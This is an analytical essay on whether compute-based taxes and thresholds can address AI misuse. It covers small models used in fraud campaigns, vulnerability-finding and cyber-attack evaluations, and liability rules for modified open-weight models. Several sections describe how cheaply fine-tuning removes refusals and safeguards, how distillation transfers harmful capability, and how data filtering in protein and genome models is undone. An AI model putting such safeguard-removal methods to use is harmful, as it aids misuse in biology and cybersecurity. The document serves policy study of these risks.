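A fraudster does not need a specialised model, because a chatbot that can write a polite business email can also write a fraudulent one. Some chatbots that write well are small enough to run on a laptop. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the American research institute RAND, estimates how much computing power this kind of misuse takes. It argues that policies aimed at high-compute models largely fail to cover low-compute ones.

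### How small a capable model can be

Puri counts a model as low-compute if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. Models of this size increasingly run on cheap hardware, especially after *quantization*, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. The definition concerns the cost of running a model, not of training it. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3 was trained on, would take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would owe $2.7 million in tax at the example rate. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the tax would be $630,000. The developer would pay this tax only once, and someone who downloaded the model to commit fraud would not have to pay it.

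Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard to see how fast small models were improving. Each score averages six tests of general ability, including mathematics, science questions and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models above a given score and found the size that a quarter of them were smaller than. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. If the amount of training text stayed the same, the tax on a model with that score would have fallen tenfold too.

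These tests are old, and the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%. The paper's access dates are mostly from May 2025, so the tenfold fall happened well before the small models of late 2026. Puri also concedes that developers may have tuned some models to do well on familiar tests without making them more useful.

### What a campaign costs to run

Puri then simulated four kinds of campaign: disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud, and blackmail with fabricated nude images. Puri based their scale on real cases. The phishing campaign copied a 2015 fraud against the network-equipment company Ubiquiti, which lost over $46 million, and the disinformation campaign copied a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, sound and images, measured the computation each piece required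 on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, and varied the assumptions at random. Puri then extended the final ranges by a further factor of ten in both directions to allow for whatever the simulation left out.

A single V100 or high-end Apple desktop chip could handle most of each range. Ten V100s, which Puri priced at a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the upper estimates for all four campaigns.

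A rough calculation for the Twitter campaign shows why so little is enough. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each:

65,000 posts × 75 tokens × 2 × 7 billion parameters ≈ 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP

At the example rate, the tax would be about seven cents, and it would apply only if the law taxed running models as well as training them.

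The simulation measures the cost of producing the material but doesn't test whether the material would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns. The evidence Puri cites is suggestive. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and matched many larger models. In others, people recognised fake faces and synthetic voices from small models only about 60% of the time. The evidence on phishing is less direct because it comes from Claude 3.5, a large model. Puri applies it to small models because several of them have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking of chatbots.

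Writing is also only part of a fraud. The phishing simulation assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts that will send the messages. The people who defrauded Ubiquiti in 2015 did so without a modern language model. A model may therefore add only modest harm when used by skilled criminals, and more when used by people who could not previously write a convincing message in the victim's language.

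### Why a lower threshold reaches legitimate users first

A government could respond by lowering the compute threshold for its rules or taxes. Puri tested this idea by estimating how much compute five ordinary workloads need. The table also includes the Twitter calculation for comparison.

| Workload | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP |
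| **Writing 65,000 posts for a disinformation campaign** | **about 7 × 10^16 FLOP** |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP |
| Screening a day's email for phishing at a firm of 1,000 people | 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP |
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP |

Puri concludes that every one of these workloads needs more compute than any of the campaigns, but the paper's estimates for the email and call-centre workloads are far below its estimate for the disinformation campaign. The email estimate also seems to contain an error. A thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens receive 10 million tokens in total, but the paper uses 800,000. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10^16 FLOP, which is still less than the disinformation campaign needs.

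A weaker version of the argument still holds. A threshold low enough to cover the Twitter campaign would also cover the protein research and the recommendation engine, whose owners have no reason to hide what they are doing. Export controls on chips, which Puri mainly has in mind, would have the same problem.

The mismatch is worse for a training tax. Only the recommendation engine in the table involves training, and its owner would owe between $1 and $10. If the law exempted small training runs, the government could tax a 7-billion-parameter chatbot only by setting the exemption below about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the tax would then also apply to ESM3 and Evo 2. The fraudster would still owe nothing, because the fraud involves no training.

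### Finding software flaws in a fragment or a whole program

Finding an unknown flaw in software is harder than writing a persuasive email. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to a limited group of users because of its skill at finding such flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

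The security firm AISLE quickly tested whether smaller models could spot the same flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight models a single function from another operating system, FreeBSD, with some context about what the function did. All eight found the flaw that Mythos had found there. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, has a *mixture of experts* design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, in this case 3.6 billion. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully, another explained most of it, and a third labeled the code robust.

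AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. It runs a system that uses many models to find and repair flaws, and Fort, its founder, argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. After a reader's challenge, Fort showed the models the FreeBSD function with the flaw repaired, and only one of seven recognised every time that the code was now safe. This matters because a model that reports flaws in all the code it reads would also report the real ones.

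Fort also notes that the models did not have to search for the flawed function, so their results are an upper bound on what they would achieve alone. Judging a preselected fragment is a much smaller task than searching a program with thousands of files. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested an intermediate case by giving five models the whole file that contained each flaw. In 80 attempts, no model gave a fully correct answer, not even the three large general-purpose flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When Semgrep narrowed the FreeBSD task to the single function, all three flagship models identified the flaw in every attempt, and an open model, Qwen 3.6-plus, did so in seven of eight. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and, like AISLE, benefits from showing that a model needs help.

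AISLE's later, larger study used 95 real flaws that its own system had discovered in eight projects. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) told ten cheap models which files to examine, usually about 900 lines in all. With four passes each, the best model found 65 of the flaws, the best open-weight model found 62, and GPT-OSS 20B found 40. The study didn't measure false alarms. All the flaws were public, so some models may have been trained on them.

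Models do far worse when they have to search for the weakness themselves. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models complete programs and a general description of a type of weakness, and asked which files contained it. Each model could issue up to 15 commands to search the program. The F1 score combines the share of the named files that were correct with the share of the correct files that the model named, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 0.229, and no general-purpose model under 10 billion parameters reached 0.05.

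Better software around a small model can make up some of the difference. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom? (2026)* reports that good tools and context sharply raised the number of serious flaws that weaker models found, but had almost no effect on the number that the strongest models found. Writing such software takes skill, but it doesn't involve training a model, so a training-compute tax wouldn't apply to it.

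### A small model built for the purpose

One small model did almost as well as GPT-5.5 at searching whole programs. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from Cisco, the largest of which has 3 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. The team fine-tuned small open models by IBM on security reasoning and on records of searches through code, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for naming the right files. The largest model scored 0.223 and cost less than $0.002 per task to run.

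Antares is the nearest equivalent in cybersecurity to a biological design model, because it is narrow, cheap and good at one sensitive task. The tax on it would be tiny. Further training takes a model of this size about 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP per billion tokens, so even 50 billion tokens would add $900 in tax. A multiplier of 40 would raise that to $36,000, still a small sum for Cisco.

False alarms are a serious weakness of the model, however. When Priyanshu and colleagues gave it programs whose developers had already fixed the flaw, it correctly reported no flaw in only 3.4% of them. Many of the same people at Cisco built both the model and the test. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting was right in 28%, which is also poor. False alarms waste time for both attackers and maintainers, but they burden maintainers more, because a maintainer has to read every report while an attacker needs only one real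 flaw.

A higher tax rate for cyber models would fall first on tools like Antares, which Cisco designed so that companies could check their own code without sending it to an outside provider. Antares is also reasonably good at ordinary code search, so a developer could truthfully register a model like it as a coding tool.

### How far the frontier leads in autonomous attacks

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into a working exploit and then move through a network, often over many hours. Government testers have measured how well models do this longer work, and the most capable models do clearly better.

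In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. One test was AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten tries. The network had no active defenders, so real companies should be harder targets. In a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, the best models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

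AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a later model, GLM-5.3, using an index from Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model released in October matched a closed model from June on three harder simulated networks. Closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke into AISI's best-defended test network in every completed run, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

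These open-weight models are large. GLM-5.2, which led the open models in AISI's July comparison, has 753 billion parameters. The government tests therefore provide little evidence about models under 30 billion parameters, but they suggest that the hardest autonomous attacks still require large models. A training-compute tax is better suited to these attacks than to fraud or biology, because the developers of the models that do most of the damage would also owe most of the tax. But they would have paid it before release, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model a few months later can remove its safeguards.

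### Compute spent when a model runs

A user can often get more from a model by letting it work longer. One way is to give it a single long attempt, in which it tests its work and corrects mistakes. Another is to make many attempts and keep any that succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

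A weak model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The user has to be able to recognise a success, which is often possible in cybersecurity because the user can check whether a program crashed.

Simecek and colleagues saw gains of this kind. Each model found about 12 to 20 more flaws in four passes through the code than in one. Three inexpensive models sharing twelve passes found 70 flaws for $66, while the strongest single model found 65 in four passes for $128. Mixing models helped because each missed different flaws. The formula overestimates the gains from repeated attempts by one model, which tends to miss the same flaw again. All ten models missed 11 of the 95 flaws, even after four passes with extra context.

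The academic study *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), which has no declared commercial interest, tested longer attempts on a single graphics card. Versions of the open model Qwen with 4 to 35 billion parameters received a program and a description of a known flaw, and had to produce an input that triggered the flaw. They succeeded in 211 of 360 runs. On the four hardest tasks, no model below 27 billion parameters succeeded in any run.

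The 27-billion-parameter model improved over three generations without getting larger. The first generation solved 1 of 12 hard runs and the second solved 4. The third also solved 4 at full precision, where it often ran out of time, and 8 in a faster, quantized version. A typical hard run involved 72 actions in the first generation and around 180 to 200 in the third. García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that the newer models learned to reason for longer, and write that this "appears to compensate for a smaller parameter count". The samples are small, and persistence did not always help. In one run, the model tried 243 different inputs that all repeated the same mistake.

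The study also shows how much the tax can depend on a model's design. In both generations that allowed a comparison, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token solved as many hard runs as a model that uses all 27 billion of its parameters. If both had been trained on the same amount of text, the mixture-of-experts model would have needed a ninth of the training compute, and its developer would have owed a ninth of the tax.

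Larger models benefit from longer attempts too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for the best current models. The weaker model with the large budget therefore completed longer tasks than the best models with the small budget. But newer models gained the most from extra tokens, so an attacker with a small model can catch up only with people who give a large model few tokens.

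A training tax does not cover any of this compute. It may even encourage more of it by making training more expensive relative to running a model. The law could extend the tax to the operations used to run models, but an attacker would owe very little. Processing 50 million tokens with a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 2.7 × 10^18 operations, which would add $2.70 to the cost of an attempted break-in. A company whose customer-service system processed a billion tokens a day with the same model would owe nearly $20,000 a year. The company probably rents its chips from a cloud provider that could report the usage, whereas the attacker can run the model on a graphics card at home.

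## Modified open-weight models: gpt-oss and filtered protein models

A *derivative model* is a model made by fine-tuning, distilling, merging or otherwise modifying another. Its maker usually starts from parameters that already hold nearly everything the original model learned, and needs compute only for the modification.

### What fine-tuning and distillation cost

Fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pre-training, on far less data. If a developer updates all the parameters in both runs, the rule of six operations per parameter per token applies to each, and the number of parameters cancels out, which leaves

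tax on fine-tuning ÷ tax on pre-training = fine-tuning tokens ÷ pre-training tokens

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and later fine-tuned them on 305 million, about 1/1,800 as many. At the example rate, the tax would be about $23,000 on the pre-training and $13 on the fine-tuning. The team's own count for the pre-training is higher, at 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP, mainly because its software repeated some calculations to save memory. Taxing that count would raise the pre-training tax to $31,000, so a tax law would have to specify whether repeated calculations count.

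Renting the chips is cheap too. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that an H100 costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its top speed. The example tax would then add about $1.20 an hour, or 30% of the rent, so someone who spent $80 on fine-tuning would owe about $24 in tax.

Removing a model's refusals usually takes even less. Developers have tried to build lasting safeguards by giving a finished model extra training, but O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning consistently undoes them within several hundred steps (updates of the parameters). The researchers suspect this kind of safety training barely changes what the model knows.

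In distillation, a stronger model writes training examples and a weaker model trains on them, so the compute is split between the two. In a small case, O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label and write examples for a program that sorts documents. Running Llama took about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the program took 6 × 10^18. The tax on the training would be $6. A further $180 for running Llama would be due only if the law counted running one model as part of training another. Distilling a chatbot would take much more compute. If a company sold access to the stronger model, that model would run on the company's chips.

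Distillation can transfer dangerous abilities even when the examples are harmless. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that fine-tuning open-weight models on harmless answers from safeguarded frontier models closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. AISLE later tested the smaller one on software flaws. Before the release, OpenAI researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure budget for chips, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. On the assumptions above, the tax on a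 $1 million budget would be about $300,000. The actual tax would probably be lower, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts, which a training tax might not count.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 "capture the flag" cybersecurity puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text.

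For comparison, the team used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and letting it use a browser, so an attacker could probably get much of it for far less than seven figures.

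Fine-tuning did little to improve performance on cybersecurity tasks. The modified model scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher than both. No model, including o3, succeeded on the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Training gpt-oss on successful solutions by a stronger OpenAI model did not help either, a poor result for distillation compared with the 71% in the research digest.

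OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, but doing so would presumably have strengthened OpenAI's conclusion by raising the rivals' scores and making gpt-oss look even less exceptional. A more serious gap is that the team did not try training gpt-oss on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from its pre-training data. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could reach the High level in small steps, even if each added little to the one before.

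Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, most clearly in cybersecurity. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could get about halfway through AISI's simulated attack on a company network, while no version of gpt-oss had completed even OpenAI's easier networks unaided. The two tests used different networks, but the gap is large.

The public evidence for biology is much thinner. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test in which a molecular biologist graded answers to one harmless question about a laboratory method. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85% at their highest settings, and the closed model Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one grader are not enough to rank models, but the blogger reports that open-weight models consistently answer such questions without modification, so a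 user may have no refusals to remove.

A developer who repeated OpenAI's test today would therefore start from a more capable model. The 2025 result is weak evidence of how dangerous a modified copy of a current model could be.

### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Since fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, some developers try to stop the model from learning dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data, which is called *data filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained their models to test how well this works.

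Their software searched each document for technical terms associated with biological threats. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of those in the main training run. A weaker filter sent flagged documents to the sorting program described above, which selected the ones to keep. The version of the filtering that used the most compute added less than 1% to the training compute.

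The team then gave the models a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test just by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter |
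|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 43% | 35% |
| Answers judged separately | 36% | 24% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests, so on the second the strict filter removed essentially all the measurable knowledge.

When the team fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on scientific papers about the filtered subjects, the models were also more than ten times as resistant as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the filtered knowledge. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the user supplied it, for example in a passage from a paper. No safeguard the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

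O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues put the chip cost of such an attack at about $50. They cite 10,000 steps as the most it takes to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as the number of steps their models withstood. The difference hardly matters for a tax, because even an attack ten times as long would incur only about $130 in tax.

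Good fine-tuning data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. O'Brien and colleagues used datasets and a test that had cost their creators over $200,000. They think collecting high-quality data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. They also say little is known about how the effort spent on such data affects an attack's success.

Filtering seems to work only if it is thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction, to stop refusing, and the two then did about equally well on biology. Anthropic instead used a classifier to find and remove harmful documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and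 colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to a baseline of random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

### Filtered protein models

Filtering also matters for policy because developers have sometimes cited it as a reason they can safely release a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026). The study tested filtering on protein models.

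Maiwald and colleagues trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They trained some on the full collection of nearly 50 million protein sequences. For others, they removed all viral proteins (0.9% of the collection), or those proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). They tested how well the models could fill in hidden amino acids, predict the effects of mutations and predict which parts of a protein touch.

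Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and had little effect on their performance on other proteins. The decline on viral proteins was greater for larger models. The mutation test measures how well a model's ranking of mutations agrees with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest sizes, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for filtered models. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23.

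The damage varied across virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for more than three-quarters of the measured decline in the ability to fill in hidden amino acids. Mutation scores for some other families hardly changed.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences it had left out. The table shows what it took to restore the models' ability to fill in hidden amino acids for the group of viral proteins that needed the most compute. The pre-training tax comes from the rule of thumb, and the chip costs come from the rental price and speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

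| Model size | Tax on pre-training | Tax on undoing the filter | Chip cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | $280 | $0.29 to $0.44 | about $1 |
| 650 million parameters | $1,200 | $4.10 to $4.60 | about $15 |
| 3 billion parameters | $5,700 | $14 to $24 | $47 to $79 |

In every row, undoing the filter takes less than half a percent of the pre-training compute. The institute calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

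The cost of undoing the filter rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to the number of parameters, undoing a similar filter on a model with 40 billion parameters, the size of Evo 2, would cost about $1,000. But the cost rose much faster than that between the two smaller sizes in the table, so the true figure could be several times higher. The pattern also may not hold for other kinds of model. The share of the training data needed for recovery grew with the size of the protein models, but Rathi and Radford's earlier study of language models found the opposite.

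The study has other limits. Maiwald and colleagues tested one model design and trained each version only once. They left out the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. They measured how well models predict the properties of viral proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert those scores into a risk of harm.

Removing some families of viruses from the training data mostly affected the models' performance on those families, which suggests that the models could not easily infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Restricting access to a small amount of sensitive data might therefore be more effective than taxing the compute used to learn from it.

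### Attempts to undo Evo 2's data exclusion

Two teams have fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 to test whether this can undo Arc's exclusion of some viruses from the model's training data.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that the amount of fine-tuning needed depended on how closely the test viruses were related to those in the fine-tuning data. For close relatives, 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $3 of chip time, brought Evo 2's predictions to the level it achieved on harmless DNA from its original training data. Predictions for more distant relatives were much harder to improve, and in one case 2,000 fine-tuning steps made no significant difference.

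Fine-tuning Evo 2 for 28.9 H100-hours, at a cost of about $116, raised its score on a test of predicting mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the scores of protein models trained on unfiltered data, though 0.164 is still a weak correlation. Evo 2 also showed signs of this ability before any fine-tuning, so filtering its training data had not removed the ability completely. Using the remaining ability would require no further training of Evo 2, so it would add nothing to the tax.

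Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, using a small set of viral genomes and four H100s. Their modified model predicted the DNA of unseen viruses better than the original did, but not significantly better than a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. On a harder prediction task, it scored about 0.6, compared with 0.8 for an existing purpose-built tool and 0.5 for chance.

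Someone who wanted that ability would therefore do better with the specialised tool than with a modified copy of Evo 2. Righetti and colleagues conclude that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse a model, but does not block them outright.

### How much risk goes untaxed

None of these experiments measured harm, but the protein study gives a rough limit on how much ability someone can regain by undoing a filter. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences brought the models back to about the level of an unfiltered model, so the risk left untaxed is roughly the risk the filter had removed. That risk seems small for ESM-2 and Evo 2 now, because their abilities with viruses are modest even without a working filter. It would grow if better biological models relied on the same safeguard.

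This is a problem for a tax that varies with the type of training data. Suppose the law multiplied the rate by 40 for any model trained on viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. Arc would save about $87 million by leaving those viruses out of Evo 2's training data. Somebody else could then fine-tune the model on the missing data. If that took 24 × 10^18 FLOP, the upper bound for the largest protein model, the tax would be $960 even at the higher rate. Fine-tuning a model as large as Evo 2 would probably take more compute, but the tax would have to be about 90,000 times higher to match Arc's saving. The discount would still provide some protection, since a filter stops casual users, but the government would give up far more revenue to encourage filtering than it would cost someone to undo it.

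For general-purpose models, the size of the untaxed risk depends on what they are compared with. OpenAI found that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models, which suggests that releasing it added little untaxed risk. But this comparison doesn't count the risk from the earlier models. If each release is slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can become large without any single release looking important. Whether the original developers should pay tax on modified copies is a separate question.

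The evidence conflicts most on what limits people who modify open-weight models. The protein study suggests that very little does, since the sequences are public and the computation costs under $80. The language-model experiments suggest that the obstacle is data, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars to collect. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, even a large compute budget and expert help could not make up for the model's general weaknesses. A tax on the modifier's FLOP would make little difference in any of these cases. It would add $24 to the cost of restoring the largest protein model, would not apply to spending on data, and would not affect how capable the next open-weight model is when someone downloads it.

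## Charging the developers who release open weights

Since people who modify a model owe almost no tax on their copies, a government might instead charge the developer who published the original weights. That developer is easy to identify and can test the model before releasing it, whereas the modifiers may be thousands of people a tax office could not find. Lawmakers have already had to decide when a model's developer should be held responsible for what other people do to it.

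### Who answers for a modified copy

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived by AGORA, is a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned one of them with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have taken on a developer's full duties. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop derivative models from causing mass casualties or similarly grave harm. *Q and A on proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on an earlier draft, gives the example of someone building on Llama-3 400B, where Meta would remain responsible for the resulting model's safety.

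The bill's final wording counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded nearly every copy that people make. The drafters probably intended the reverse. A developer would still have had to consider cheap copies, because the bill separately required a procedure for assessing the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

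In the EU, the threshold depends on the original model's training compute. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A modification usually counts as significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It expected few modifications to qualify at first. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

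New York's RAISE Act originally covered distillation too. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. But the Act's duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a developer below that threshold that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have had no duties. The clause mainly covered the smaller models that large laboratories distil from their own larger models.

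Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the distillation clause (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it used that much computation itself, so fine-tuning somebody else's model does not normally bring it under the law.

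The next table shows whether each rule would make the modifier responsible for four hypothetical derivatives. The first three start from a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the last from one trained with 10^24 FLOP. The costs are based on the rental price and chip speed in the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, or about $3.30 per 10^18 FLOP.

| Derivative | Compute and cost | SB 1047 | EU guidelines | RAISE, 2025 | RAISE, amended |
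|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy with refusals removed | 10^21 FLOP, $3,300 | No | No | No | No |
| Distilled model | 2 × 10^24 FLOP, $6.5 million | No | Yes, as a new model | Only if its maker is a large developer | No |
| Heavily fine-tuned copy | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $98 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuned copy of the smaller model | 4 × 10^23 FLOP, $1.3 million | No | Yes | No | No |

The EU guidelines cover the distilled model only because it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, which normally makes a language model a general-purpose model regardless of what it learned from. The heavily fine-tuned copy falls outside them because its fine-tuning used less than a third of the original model's training compute, which is 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

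No rule makes the person who removes a model's refusals responsible, and the dangerous modifications that need the least compute resemble removing refusals. Undoing the filter on the largest protein model took at most 0.4% of its pre-training compute, about an eightieth of what the EU's one-third rule would require to make the modifier responsible.

The Commission's reasoning partly supports charging the original developer in such cases. The Commission moves responsibility to the modifier after a large modification because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk, but a developer can easily foresee that somebody will remove a model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes it as unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

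New York will charge large developers pro rata shares of the cost of administering the amended Act. The Act does not set a higher share for developers that publish their weights.

### A charge for the risk that release adds

A corrective charge on the releaser would equal the expected harm that publication adds:

charge = (chance of catastrophe with the release − chance without it) × damage

The chance without the release includes everything people could do with existing models, textbooks and their own skill. The difference between the two chances is the *marginal risk* of the release.

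Suppose a catastrophe would cost $20 billion and has a 0.20% chance of happening over the next five years if a developer publishes a certain model. The charge then depends on what else is available.

| What is already public | Chance with release | Chance without release | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equivalent model | 0.20% | 0.19% | $2 million |
| No equivalent model | 0.20% | 0.04% | $32 million |

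The model's training compute is the same in both rows, so a training-compute tax would be the same too.

OpenAI tried to measure this kind of difference with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so the biology charge on gpt-oss would have been close to the charge for the model with a public equivalent. But a tax office would have to convert a gap of a few points in test scores into a change of perhaps a hundredth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe, and there is no accepted way to do that.

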